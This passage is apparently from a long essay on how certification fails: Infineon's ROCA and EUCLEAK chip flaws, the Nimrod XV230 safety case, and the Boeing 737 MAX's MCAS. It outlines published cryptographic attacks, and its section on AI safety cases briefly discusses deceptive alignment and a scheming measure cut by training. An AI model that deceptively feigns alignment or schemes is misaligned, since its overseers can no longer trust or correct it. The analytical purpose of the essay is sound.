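The vendor also decides what the evaluation covers. A version of Windows got a level 4 certificate on the assumption that its users were not hostile and its machines were well managed. A network camera passed an evaluation that treated its network connection as trusted, because attackers supposedly could not connect anything to the local network. Infineon's flaws, however, were within the scope of its evaluations, since its certificates named the cryptographic library, with its version number, as an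 optional part of the product.

### ROCA and the restricted primes

RSA is a widely used method of encrypting and signing data. To create a pair of RSA keys, a chip picks two large random prime numbers, p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product, N. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can forge the owner's signature and read messages encrypted for the owner. Working them out should be practically impossible for keys of the usual length, 2,048 bits.

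Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, which has to test one random candidate after another. Infineon's library built its candidates from a formula instead, most likely to save time. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the formula in 2017 without seeing any of the code, by studying a large number of keys that the chips had produced. Every prime had this form:

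p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a fixed number, the product of at least the first few dozen primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a vary from key to key. For a 512-bit key, p has 256 bits, but k has only 37 bits and a has 62. The chip therefore chose p from about 2^99 candidates when it should have had about 2^256.

Even 2^99 is far too many to try one by one, but an attacker does not have to guess k. In 1996 Don Coppersmith published a way to find a prime factor of N when about half of the factor's bits are known, and a version of it works when the attacker knows the factor's remainder after division by a large enough number. So the attacker guesses a, calculates the remainder, lets Coppersmith's method find k and checks whether the resulting p divides N. With the full M there are still too many values of a to try. However, M is much bigger than the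 method needs, and the researchers replaced it with one of its own divisors. The primes still fit the formula, but far fewer remainders are possible. The worst-case costs in 2017 were:

| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost on rented Amazon machines |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 3 × 10^25 years | $8 × 10^27 |
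| 4,096 bits | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion |

An attacker would need half of this on average. The work also divides easily between computers, so a thousand rented machines could break any 2,048-bit key within about 17 days. The attacker needs only the public key and never has to touch the card.

The formula also makes weak keys easy to recognise. Dividing N by M leaves a remainder that is a power of 65537 modulo M. A laptop can check for this in microseconds, and the probability that a random 512-bit key would pass is about 2^-154. An evaluation laboratory could in principle have found the pattern as the researchers did, by generating many keys and looking at their remainders, though that test is much easier to think of afterwards. Nemec and colleagues found the library in devices certified to Common Criteria level 5+ and traced the flawed code back to at least 2012.

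"The Return of Coppersmith's Attack" partly blames the way certification treats secrecy. A product earns extra "points" if its implementation is hard for attackers to obtain. This is reasonable up to a point, since a secret design takes longer to attack. But secrecy also keeps out researchers who might report a flaw. Meanwhile, the maker keeps selling chips that often can't be repaired, because the library is stored in memory that can't be rewritten.

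### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use the chip in their identity card to log in to nearly 5,000 services, sign documents and vote online. Nemec and colleagues randomly sampled 130,152 citizens from the country's public directory of keys and found 71,417 vulnerable keys, or 55%. They also checked 4,414 e-residents, foreigners who hold an Estonian digital identity, and every one had a vulnerable key. Breaking a key cost roughly $20,000 on average, which was too expensive for impersonating the whole country but affordable for an attack on a minister or the head of a company.

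The researchers told Infineon about the vulnerability in February 2017. Estonia found out on 30 August, when the researchers contacted it themselves, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017). Municipal elections with online voting were a few weeks away.

A warning had gone to every EU government on 20 June, in a memo based on a report from an Austrian health-service provider. But it named two card products and the company that had put them together, not Infineon. Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the Estonian card from those two products by following references between public certificates. They reached two Infineon chips and more than a hundred other certificates, but not Estonia's, because its card used a different certified chip with the same library. The certificates contained the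 information Estonia needed, but it was very hard to use, because an official would have had to realise that the fault was in the library and search for that.

Estonian officials first estimated that the flaw affected almost 750,000 ID cards and called the risk theoretical. In *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, Schneier (2017) guessed that it was worse than they were saying. On 3 November, the government blocked the electronic credentials of 760,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017).

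Estonia recovered better than most countries could have. Cardholders could renew their credentials from a home computer with a card reader. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* describes how engineers moved the system from RSA to elliptic curves, a different branch of cryptography. The review in the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) partly credits luck or foresight in the card's design, which already included several cryptographic libraries. It reports 800,000 flawed Estonian cards among at least a billion affected chips worldwide.

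### EUCLEAK, a leak through timing

The second flaw was in Infineon's code for elliptic-curve signatures. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in. The Infineon chip inside stores a private key, which is never supposed to leave the chip, and uses it to sign a challenge from the website.

For each signature, the chip picks a fresh random number, k, which must also stay secret. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. If h is a digest of the signed message and n is a fixed public number, anyone who learns k can calculate the private key d:

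d = (k × s − h) / r mod n

While signing, the chip has to divide by k, modulo n. Infineon's code did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose durations depend on the input. A probe held just above the chip picks up electromagnetic emissions that show how long each step takes. The chip first multiplied k by a random number, or mask, evidently to protect this calculation. But the mask had only 32 bits. Roche recovered the masked number from the timings, and a computer can search the roughly 4 billion possible masks to find k. An evaluator who checked only whether the code masked k would have missed this weakness.

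To carry out the attack, a thief has to steal the YubiKey for a few minutes, open its plastic case, take the measurements and ideally return it in a new case before the owner notices. If the owner also uses a password, the thief needs that too, and each online account requires a separate set of measurements. The equipment costs about €10,000, although Roche used a more expensive oscilloscope for the YubiKey. His company, NinjaLab, advises people to keep using the affected devices because they protect against fake login pages, which are a far more common danger.

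The need for physical access makes the flaw less dangerous, but it does not excuse the failure to find it during certification. Makers sell these chips to protect secrets even from an attacker who has the chip in hand, and the laboratories test them for exactly this kind of attack. Roche estimates that the flaw was present for more than 14 years, during which the chips and the vulnerable code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. The vulnerability analysis in these evaluations was at level 5, the highest level, or at level 4 for TPMs, the security chips in personal computers. The overall assurance level was below the maximum of 7; the YubiKey's chip, for example, had a level 6+ certificate.

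If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 5% chance of catching the leak, the chance of all of them missing it would have been less than 2% (0.95^80). Either the chance of catching it was much lower or the evaluations were far from independent, and probably both. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually does a product's later evaluations. Much of the code was presumably also the same each time, so the later certificates added little assurance beyond the first few.

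The leak was also hard to exploit. Early in 2022, Roche noticed that the calculation took a varying amount of time, which surprised him in such a sensitive operation. By the summer of 2023 his attack had failed and he had closed the project. He reopened it in 2024, reconstructed more of Infineon's algorithm and succeeded that March. A laboratory might have seen the same variation and reasonably concluded that nobody could use it. The attack became much easier after he published the method. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reports that a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced it in two weeks. So a chip can be safe in practice because an attack takes years to develop, then stop being safe when someone publishes the attack, even though its certificate stays the same.

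Infineon told Roche in July 2024 that it had a working fix, a mask as long as the numbers used in the signature. It offered him a corrected chip to test, but he declined, because he could not check the fix properly without the source code and the evaluation laboratories could. He apparently still trusted them with this, even after finding what they had missed. (Nemec and colleagues had written that Infineon supplied its RSA library only in compiled form, even for certification. Perhaps the laboratories that evaluate the chip itself see the source, while those that evaluate other companies' products built on it do not.)

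BSI then issued three new certificates for TPMs with updated software and was still analysing other products, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. It had already found that the German identity card was not vulnerable. By March 2025, Infineon's newer chip families had corrected versions of the library, but the oldest family, which includes the YubiKey 5's chip, did not, according to a conference talk by Roche (2025), *EUCLEAK*. The YubiKey's maker had switched to its own library in May 2024, but owners cannot update the keys it had already sold. Recertifying the new version therefore does not fix most of the chips people already carry.

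### Who picks the laboratory

Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, security researchers then at Cambridge, had broken several certified products used in banking. In *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), they argue that evaluations missed the products' flaws partly because certification had departed from the advice of the Ware Report, a 1970 study for the US Department of Defense that shaped later schemes, including Common Criteria.

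The Ware Report recommended that experts test a system on behalf of the authority responsible for running it. Under an early scheme that grew out of the report, the National Security Agency did the testing itself. Under Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which creates the same conflict of interest as with payment-card assessors. The national body is supposed to prevent this through its power to grant certificates and revoke laboratories' licences. But it relies mainly on the laboratory's report, and in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no licence that had been revoked. Laboratories with high standards complained to them about losing business.

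One of their examples is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers type their PIN. It was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, which required protection against devices that record PINs. The researchers found that a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paper clip onto a wire that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back had room for the recording device. When the researchers asked who had evaluated the terminal, nobody would tell them or show them the report. They later learned that a licensed laboratory had done the work with no national body checking it. The British payments association called such products "evaluated" rather than "certified", but few shopkeepers probably noticed the distinction.

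In another case, a strict evaluation covered a device's hardware but not the banking software that ran on it. IBM's 4758 module protected banks' cryptographic keys with tamper-detecting mesh and sensors for temperature and X-rays, and its hardware earned the highest level of FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. The software blocked the export of strong keys encrypted under a single weak key, but it let an attacker join two weak keys into what looked like a strong one. The attacker could crack each half separately, which took two days in 2001, and then decrypt everything exported under the pair.

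Murdoch and colleagues also point out that Common Criteria certifies a design. The Ware Report called for a further inspection of each system after installation, including how its owner ran it. A smart card that Janovsky and colleagues discuss shows why such a check could matter even when one certified product uses another. The card used a certified cryptographic toolkit that offered both secure functions and faster, unprotected ones, and the card's developers seem to have picked the fast ones by mistake.

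This diagnosis explains the PIN terminal and the IBM module better than Infineon. The evaluation covered the flawed library, national bodies issued the certificates, and nobody has shown that the laboratories were lenient with the company. Roche calls them "highly skilled". Paying laboratories differently might have made them search longer, but it is unclear whether they would have found a leak that took Roche two years to exploit.

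### Known flaws in 5,356 certificates

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure, across the whole scheme, whether a higher assurance level means a safer product. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match the products with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. They found at least one known flaw for 88 of the active certificates (5%) and 274 of the archived ones (7%). About 41% of the flaws were already public when the product got its certificate. Some of those products may have included a fix, but the certification documents often do not make this clear. In at least one case, the vendor did not correct three such flaws until three years after certification.

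The researchers then compared each product's assurance level with the number of flaws that became known while its certificate was valid. Products at higher levels had about as many recorded flaws as the rest. The rank correlation was −0.02, which is not statistically significant, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that the number of flaws always falls as the level rises.

Flaws were less severe at higher levels, however. The correlation between level and average severity was −0.28, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Some individual requirements had slightly stronger correlations, including vulnerability analysis at −0.34 and test coverage at −0.33. This is the best statistical evidence in favour of the scheme, and severity should matter to users because one catastrophic flaw can matter more than ten minor ones. The researchers call these relationships strong,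 which seems generous, because a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings.

It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to the evaluations. Vendors seek different levels for different kinds of product, and severity scores are usually higher for flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network. If products at higher levels tend to be simpler or less exposed, their flaws would look milder even if evaluation achieved nothing. But popular products attract more researchers, and if those products also tend to have higher levels, the extra scrutiny could hide a real reduction in the number of flaws.

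These comparisons exclude smart cards because the database linked only two distinct flaws to certified ones, so the correlations provide little evidence about chips like Infineon's. ROCA was linked to 16 certificates, and a flaw in chips from a rival company, NXP, was linked to seven. Janovsky and colleagues explain that the smart-card industry does not use the database as its main place to report flaws. Even the entry for ROCA at first mentioned only TPMs, although most of Infineon's smart cards had the same library.

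A count like this includes a flaw only if someone finds and reports it, and if the product's name in the database resembles the name on the certificate. The software could match only 684 certificates, or 13%, to any product in the catalogue. Flaws in smart cards are especially hard to look for and find, because the code is secret and the researcher needs laboratory equipment and patience. A short list of known flaws may mean that the chips are very secure or that few people have examined them. When Janovsky and colleagues published their analysis in 2023, the EUCLEAK flaw was more than a decade old but did not appear in the database.

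## The Nimrod aircraft and its safety case

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. Britain's Ministry of Defence relied on a safety case, a written argument that the aircraft was acceptably safe, which the ministry and its contractors finished in 2005. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started at a hot air duct, a hazard that the safety case had listed and rated "Tolerable".

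### From rules to arguments

Until the 1970s, British safety law was mostly a collection of specific rules for particular industries, and the government usually added a rule after an accident showed the need for it. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains that regulators could not rewrite such rules as fast as technology changed. In 1970 Lord Robens began a government review that led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The Act set goals and left employers to work out how to meet them. It did not require safety cases, which the nuclear industry had been producing since 1965, but many companies adopted them to show that they had met the goals.

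The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, wanted each offshore operator to demonstrate "to itself" that its activities were safe, and to keep discussing the matter with a regulator. Parliament made safety cases compulsory offshore in 1992, and the MOD required them for military aircraft from September 2002.

A safety case starts from a broad claim, for example that an aircraft is safe to fly on patrol. The people writing it break this down into smaller claims, such as that fuel cannot reach a hot pipe in a certain compartment, and support each one with evidence such as leak records or test results. They also have to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped develop the method, warned that people often neglect this explanation and just pile up evidence. A company can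 comply with a prescriptive rule by fitting the required valve, but in a safety case it has to explain why that valve is enough for its own platform.

British practice requires a safety case to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), not that there is no risk. An operator can stop reducing a risk when any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

### The loss of XV230

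The aircraft, XV230, was the first Nimrod to enter RAF service. On its last flight it refuelled from a tanker in mid-air. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, sent a Mayday call and descended towards Kandahar. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

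The fire began in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment in the lower fuselage that contained fuel pipes and a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees. According to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, the duct allowed the crew to restart an engine they had shut down in flight, using hot air from another engine. The bay had no automatic fire suppression, and nobody on board could reach it.

After an RAF Board of Inquiry had identified the probable physical causes, the government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. Its summary chapter, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley installed the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected it to an extra cooling system, so the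 duct was hot for much of the flight, not just when an engine was starting. In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling.

Haddon-Cave concluded that the most likely cause was fuel overflowing during refuelling, and the second most likely was a leaking fuel coupling. Overflowing fuel could leave through a valve just in front of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints. If that happened, nothing on the aircraft broke, because the valve and the duct both worked as designed. Mechanics who inspected each part separately would have found nothing wrong. Somebody had to consider the parts together, which is what a safety case is for.

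### How the fatal hazard became "Tolerable"

BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001. The MOD's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work cost about £400,000 in total.

BAE's engineers recorded the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73, but they did not assess it properly. When they handed over their work, 40% of the hazards were still marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of these hazards, the reports only recommended further work. According to the review, BAE's managers gave the impression at meetings in 2004 that the job was complete, and deliberately did not tell their customer how much was unfinished.

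Anyone who read the reports carefully could have found this out. The MOD team did not read them carefully, and had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the most important meeting and later approved the work, although its staff had not read any of BAE's reports. The MOD team then had to judge the remaining hazards itself, and rated hazard H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, Baber, told the inquest that an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable". He thought a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action.

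In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". He also blamed pressure from above, since the MOD's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years.

The Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military flying, compared several statements in the safety case with the real aircraft:

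| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The duct was in use only while engines were starting | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some sections had none |
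| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The last estimate was far too low if it covered all the couplings on an aircraft together. At one leak per million hours, 30 leaks a year would require about 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. The crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, could have corrected most of these errors, but none of them had helped with the safety case and very few knew it existed. The claim of fire protection that did not exist probably did the most harm, because it gave readers a reason not to worry about a fire in the bay.

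Haddon-Cave's main explanation for this carelessness is that nearly everyone involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They saw the safety case as a way of writing down what they already knew, so it became a paperwork exercise.

Thirty years of flying is real evidence of safety, but it is weaker than it sounds when the disaster is rare. A fleet that averages one such fire every 30 years still has a 37% chance of going 30 years without one. Conditions had also changed. More than half of those years came before the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted, and the RAF had been flying the ageing aircraft harder since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

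### The contractors' response and the "risk case"

BAE first responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), issued the day after the review, admits failings in how the company had applied its own procedures and apologises "unreservedly". Two weeks later its chairman, Dick Olver, was less contrite. Asked about the review at a public lecture, he replied that only 19 BAE officials had been interviewed and that he would not be blown off course, according to *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) by Campaign Against Arms Trade, which was protesting outside. QinetiQ (2009) appointed a former High Court judge to oversee its own investigation.

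In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, but he complained that military ones had produced "paper safety". Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check how a safety case had been produced rather than whether it was right. Cullen had already heard similar evidence about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, where one witness said that audits "tended to chase paper trails". Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year BAE started work on the Nimrod safety case.

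Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The MOD would write them itself and keep them short and readable, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also recommended an independent regulator for military aviation. Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued that December. The Military Aviation Authority opened in April 2010.

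The new name did not last, and the authority's manual still calls the document a safety case and defines it as a case that a system "is safe". More worryingly, the authority found that safety cases were too often just collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to a claim, which was one of the faults the review was supposed to correct.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is partly to blame. She advised the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were urging the United States to adopt safety cases. She studied them and opposed the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). She later summarised her reasons in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers that took its title from a newspaper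 article (Leveson, 2014).

The first is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. An engineer whose job is to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons why it is safe. A reviewer who reads the argument is likely to follow the same reasoning. Leveson wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

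Her other reasons are more practical. No regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might present, and checking these arguments takes a lot of staff. Norway had about 100 qualified people for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She also saw little evidence that safety cases work better than rules, and pointed out that civil aviation, which has one of the best accident records, relies on prescriptive certification.

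Peter Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Leveson had relied too much on Nimrod, a badly flawed example. He had helped develop Britain's offshore regime and was the main designer of Australia's offshore regulator, so he was defending his own work. He accepted that confirmation bias is a danger and said regulators must therefore challenge each safety case rigorously. Kelly had also written that the method needs somebody with the skill to attack the argument as well as somebody to write it. On this view, the writers and reviewers of a good safety case have tried hard to prove it wrong.

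Wilkinson also argued that prescriptive rules have the same weakness, because they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. Rushby similarly argues in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the committee that writes a standard must have had some argument for why its requirements are enough, but usually doesn't write it down, so nobody else can check it. Ladkin (2014), in the same *NYTimes* discussion, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the regulator would not suffer from confirmation bias "in spades".

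The accident records do not settle the dispute. Leveson herself had warned earlier in the same discussion that it is "dicey at best" to link accident rates in different countries to their ways of regulating, and comparing civil aviation with offshore drilling has the same problem. Wilkinson cited a 2003 review for the British regulator, which found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. But he agreed that there were few rigorous studies. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

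The Nimrod case partly supports both critics and defenders of safety cases. Critics can point to the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", which is close to a textbook example of confirmation bias. Defenders are right that people did the job badly, in the sense that BAE's engineers listed the fatal hazard and a reviewer who merely counted the open items would have known that the work was unfinished. However, the MOD had an independent adviser, who did not read the reports. If the method is only as good as the person who challenges it, it matters how often that person does the work.

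Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, took roughly this position in his reply to Leveson. He thought a properly made safety case should be at least as good as prescriptive rules, but he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently made them properly. He wrote that if a car is very safe below 40 miles an hour and everyone drives it at 50, at some point one has to stop calling it a safe car. He suggested experiments on reviewers, such as testing whether they miss more errors when led to expect a safe system. Researchers could plant errors in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find, as others did with faults in a web shop to test the payment-card scanners.

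### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers began to adopt safety cases in about 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute has published templates. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that this work uses the name and reputation of safety cases but leaves out much of the practice. They work at York, which has been a centre of the method for decades. They argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, and that this justification fails if the researchers leave out what those industries do.

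Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. In aviation, engineers start the safety case while they are designing the system and update it until they scrap the system. AI safety cases mostly deal with the decision to release a finished model, and the argument is that the model is safe because the developer has tested it and found nothing too dangerous. They object that nobody considers an aircraft safe merely because it did not crash in testing. They argue that it is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the tests are only one part of the case.

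Kelly had pointed out that if a safety case is left until last, a redesign may by then cost too much, so its writers put together the best excuse they can from the available evidence. He called the result an "apologetic safety case". An AI developer that has spent a large sum training a model would obviously be tempted to write one.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between. If the model fails a set of hacking tasks, someone still has to explain why those tasks were hard enough and why the model would not do better with more help. They also criticise a suggestion that arguments about a developer's safety culture matter only for weaker models. They think culture matters more as models become more capable, and the behaviour of the Nimrod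 team supports this view.

As an alternative, they sketch a safety case covering two dangers: a model helping somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. For the first, the developer would examine the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer would add a stage in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. Somebody would then have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

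This is a sensible way to organise the work, but the comparison with aircraft is limited. An engineer can usually explain from physics why moving a fuel pipe away from a hot duct makes a fire less likely. AI developers can record which data they removed and what training they did, but they are much less able to predict how this will change a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore mostly process evidence until somebody tests the result. The paper's example of successful risk reduction, a training method that cut a measure of scheming from more than 10% to less than 1%, depends on such tests. AI safety cases should probably start earlier, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, but they will have to rely more on testing than aircraft safety cases do.

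The paper also answers two earlier criticisms from AI researchers. Greenblatt had argued that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that his criticism applies to the "paper safety" that engineers already condemn. Bowen and colleagues had written that, under the MOD's standards, testing can stop once there is a single compelling safety case. This seems to misread the rules, since the MOD expects its staff to keep reviewing a system until it leaves service. Their description is closer to what happened with the Nimrod, whose safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

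## The Boeing 737 MAX and compliance with certification rules

Civil aviation was Leveson's main example of prescriptive certification working well, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest challenge to her view. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the airliner in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the design had met the rules.

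### Type certification and delegation

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. To get one from the FAA, the manufacturer has to show through tests and analysis that the design meets a long list of airworthiness standards, including standards for how the aircraft handles at low speed and how often its systems may fail.

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX as an amendment to that certificate. A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft generally has to show compliance only for the parts it changed and the areas those changes affect. Boeing could therefore meet a mixture of standards, some from 1967. The FAA also excused Boeing from fitting a modern system that ranks simultaneous warnings for the pilots, because the company argued that this would be impractical and expensive.

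In 2019 the FAA asked experts from NASA, nine foreign regulators and its own staff to review how it had certified the flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for modified aircraft, but that the procedure did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes or how pilots would cope with them.

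Manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. American law lets the FAA authorise them to act on its behalf, and most regulators do something similar because delegation gives them access to more expertise. The review team thought delegation was not unsafe in itself, provided the regulator supervised it. But Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX and later delegated more. It also initially kept safety documents for the system that contributed to both crashes, but later delegated them too.

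An employee who checks the employer's work for the government has a conflict of interest. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016 among its employees in this role. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it, although 90% said they felt comfortable raising it with their managers.

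### MCAS, a feature added to meet the rules

The system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software in the flight control computer. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, and in some manoeuvres its nose tended to rise too readily. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier models. More specifically, the review team says the aircraft might have failed the FAA's handling standards without it. Boeing therefore added MCAS largely to meet those standards.

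Two vanes, one on each side of the fuselage, measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of them. If that vane showed too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could repeat this. A faulty vane could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

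Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, the aircraft behaved unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. So Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the stabilizer farther there. Two senior managers approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. One of them, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the House committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS depended on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

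Boeing had analysed possible failures using Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that a new assessment was unnecessary because high speed was the critical case. A given stabilizer movement does have more effect at high speed, but Boeing had just increased the movement at low speed.

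On the morning of the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it. Boeing's chief executive later said the company had wanted to give pilots only the information they needed to fly the aircraft.

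Boeing also had commercial reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact", so staff planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft, and Southwest had ordered 200. The FAA received some information about MCAS, but in fragments that went to separate groups. The review team believed that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose.

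### Four seconds to respond

Aviation standards set lower probability limits for failures with worse effects. The limit is 10^-7, or one in ten million, for a "hazardous" failure and 10^-9 per flight hour for the most critical functions. But the severity of a failure depends partly on how the pilots respond. If they correct it quickly, the engineers can put it in a milder category, and the system does not have to be as reliable.

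Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome. In ten seconds it would move 2.7 degrees, unless MCAS reached its limit first.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allows one second for noticing a fault and three for reacting. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting these figures. The three-second allowance dates back to at least the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming, unlike an airline pilot on a passenger flight. NASA researchers had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem.

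In a Boeing simulator test in November 2012, more than three years before the redesign, a test pilot took over ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, along with a typical reaction time of about four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never told the FAA, because no rule required it to.

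The typical time matched the assumption, but for a rare and deadly failure the slow pilots matter more. Suppose that one crew in ten is too slow, and that a faulty sensor sets off MCAS once in a million flight hours. The result is a catastrophe every ten million hours, which is a hundred times as often as the 10^-9 limit allows. (These figures are invented, since nobody has published the real ones.)

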